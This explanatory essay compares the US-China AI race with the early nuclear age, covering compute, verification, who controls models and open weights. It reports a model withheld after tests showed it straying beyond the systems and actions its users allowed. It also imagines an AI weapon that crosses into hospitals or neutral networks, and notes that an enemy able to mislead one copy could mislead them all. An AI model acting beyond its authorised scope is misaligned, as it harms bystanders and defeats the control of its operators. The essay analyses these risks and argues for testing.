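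Chips would still matter if China stole the best American model. Both countries would have the same AI, but American companies could run about 16 copies for each Chinese one. This would be a large advantage in work that many copies can share, such as searching millions of lines of code for flaws. The United States had a similar advantage after August 1949, when it had lost its monopoly but still had far more bombs than the Soviet Union.

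### How would anyone know who was ahead?

Airborne debris revealed the first Soviet bomb, but the Modern War Institute expects no comparable signal when a country first deploys a superintelligent AI. It thinks people may take a while to recognize what they have.

Public tests cover only the models that companies let others use. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies tend to release new models quickly, while American ones often hold theirs back. American officials can therefore see most of what China has. Chinese officials have to guess what OpenAI or Anthropic is using internally, and they could easily overestimate it.

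Computing power is easier to observe than the quality of a secret model. Large data centers need buildings, electricity and cooling, which leave physical traces, much as the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld were a clue to Soviet uranium production. But a photograph of a data center does not show which model is running there or whether an army is using it. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often identical. To tell the two apart, inspectors would have to look into a country's commercial and military secrets.

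Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments may misjudge each other. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages companies to neglect safety. Kreps's case for openness seems stronger than her case for speed, since a faster race would also leave governments less time to check what their rivals had built.

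Even accurate measurements of a lead might not reassure anyone. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be before it could safely slow down, nobody had a clear answer.

### Who controls the model?

Private companies ran many of the Manhattan Project's plants, but the government owned the bombs, and the president decided whether to use them. Today the company that owns a frontier model decides who may use it and for what, as Anthropic did when it limited the Pentagon's use of Claude. The US government has power over these companies as a large customer and regulator, but President Trump's order to stop using Claude did not quickly end the military's dependence on it.

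A company can also give away a capability by publishing a model's weights. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, so that companies and governments could run it on their own systems. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Once weights are public, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. An open-weight release gives the model to every country with enough chips to run it, whereas the first Soviet bomb added one nuclear power.

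The best closed models are several months ahead of open-weight models, but their owners can change, restrict or withdraw them. An armed force can keep an open-weight model for as long as it likes and run it on its own computers. A country that does not trust American companies might sensibly prefer an open-weight model.

### What if the model exceeds its orders?

In late September 2026 Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to the systems and actions its users had allowed.

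A tank can break down and a bomb can fail to explode, as many Polaris warheads probably would have in the 1960s, but an AI model could fail in a new way, by choosing a different target. A model sent to disable one military network might go through the systems of a hospital or a neutral country's telephone company because that was the easiest route. Modern War Institute notes that nuclear security mostly means controlling people, while AI safety also requires controlling the system itself.

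When an armed force runs many copies of an AI model, even a rare fault is likely to occur somewhere. If the model exceeds its orders in one operation out of 1,000, the chance of at least one incident in 1,000 operations is about 63 percent. Bomber crews also make mistakes, but different crews rarely make the same one at the same time. Copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so an enemy that learns how to mislead one may be able to mislead them all.

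Testing for such a fault takes time. To be 95 percent confident that a model exceeds its orders less than once in 1,000 operations, testers need about 3,000 operations without an incident. A GPT-6.2 Astra run in AISI's hardest hacking test typically costs $168. At that price, 3,000 operations would cost about $500,000, which is cheap for an armed force. Making the tests realistic is harder, because a model that behaves well on a simulated network may not behave well on an enemy's. The force might also have to repeat the work after every update.

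A government that fears losing its lead may be tempted to skip some testing. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully share human goals. He could be right about a tool that sorts photographs for an analyst to check, but he is much less likely to be right about a model that attacks networks by itself, since one mistake could bring another country into a war. A government seven months ahead could spend three months on testing and still field its model first, but it would have to trust its estimate of the lead.
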